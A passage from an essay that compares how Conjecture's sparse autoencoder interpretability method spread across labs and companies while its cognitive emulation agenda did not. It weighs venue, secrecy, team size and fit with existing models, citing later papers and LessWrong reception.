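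Progress was slow at first. In April 2023, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* gave results on a very small language model and said the team had had little time for the project. Researchers outside Conjecture later reproduced the results on synthetic data in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, they wrote and released their own. They thanked Sharkey, who had left the company by then, for answering questions, and noted that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced the work.

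In September 2023 a team that included Sharkey applied the method to real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The researchers used an automated test to score how easily people could understand the features, and used the features to trace which parts of a model's activity mattered for a particular task. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In October 2023 Anthropic published its own detailed demonstration, for which it trained autoencoders with up to 131,000 features on eight billion examples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons.

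Companies then took up the method before anyone had settled how well it worked. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* applied it to a much larger model from Meta, and the first work it cites is the 2022 report. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* described sparse autoencoders as a popular tool. It also found that they got broadly similar quality scores on trained networks and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If the scores cannot distinguish the two, they are poor evidence that the method finds what a model has learned.

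### One company, two outcomes

Conjecture announced cognitive emulation ten weeks after its sparse autoencoder report, on the same forum and under the same secrecy policy. Comparing the two therefore avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison between Conjecture and, say, Oxford. Conjecture's earlier interpretability work on the "polytope lens", which proposed studying regions of a network's activity instead of single neurons, is a useful third case.

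| Work | Published | LessWrong points | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope lens | September 2022 | 144 | Think about networks differently; Conjecture itself saw negligible practical use |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | 154 | Train one on any model whose activity they could record |
| Cognitive emulation | February 2023 | 195 | Discuss the idea, but not build it |

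Cognitive emulation got the highest score of the three and drew 46 comments, twice as many as the sparse autoencoder report. Publishing on a forum therefore can't explain why only the autoencoders spread. The forum had the right readers for the autoencoder work, including people at Anthropic, and those readers carried the method to conferences and companies. The forum would have been a worse place to reach programmers who build agents for businesses and have no interest in AI safety. So venue may have mattered more for CAIS and the open agency model, which were partly advice to the whole industry.

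The company's size can't explain the difference either. According to the defender, this sort of work took about three people two weeks. Sharkey and his colleagues had no baseline to beat, so they invented data with known answers and checked their method against them. Conjecture could have tested part of cognitive emulation in a similar way, for example by writing a thousand imaginary maintenance reports and checking whether a module that extracts each generator's rating made only the mistakes that engineers had predicted from reading its steps. Such a test would have revealed little about how to build powerful AI.

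Secrecy explains more, though it mattered what Conjecture kept secret. It withheld the code for the autoencoders, but the report described the method so completely that readers could write their own and start work that week. For cognitive emulation, Conjecture withheld the method itself, so readers of the post could only ask questions.

Interest did not revive once Conjecture became more open, which suggests that secrecy was not the only obstacle. On LessWrong, the more detailed roadmap of December 2024 got 50 points and 10 comments, about a quarter of what the original post had received. No outside group is known to have taken up the design afterwards. The roadmap may have come too late, because general models were much stronger by then, and an equally detailed plan in early 2023 might have done better.

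The other large difference is how well each idea fitted the models people already had. A sparse autoencoder can be applied to an existing model without changing it, so anyone who works on language models can add one to their research. Adopting cognitive emulation meant no longer building systems in the usual way. But fit alone isn't enough. The polytope lens also applied to existing networks, and Conjecture had polished it for months, yet Conjecture concluded that it gave people no clear new way to interpret a network. Sparse autoencoders gave them a procedure to run and a list of features to look at.

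The autoencoders also addressed a problem that researchers elsewhere were already studying. Anthropic's team, which was developing similar methods, described the reports that led to the September 2023 paper as independent work prompted by Anthropic's research on superposition. Sparse autoencoders would therefore probably have spread even if Conjecture had never published. Nobody outside Conjecture was working towards cognitive emulation, so that design depended entirely on the company's ability to recruit people, explain the idea and keep working on it.

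This comparison is biased because the autoencoders were selected in hindsight as Conjecture's success. It also compares a method that can be written in two lines of mathematics with a plan for a new kind of AI. Even a well-funded and completely open laboratory would find the plan much harder to spread.

Small size did matter indirectly. Conjecture believed the field needed many different approaches, but in its retrospective it decided that its limited funding could support only one unifying agenda. A laboratory with several hundred researchers could have kept a few people on sparse autoencoders while trying something more ambitious. Conjecture made cognitive emulation its main direction about seven months before the September 2023 paper appeared, and by then Sharkey was continuing the autoencoder work elsewhere.
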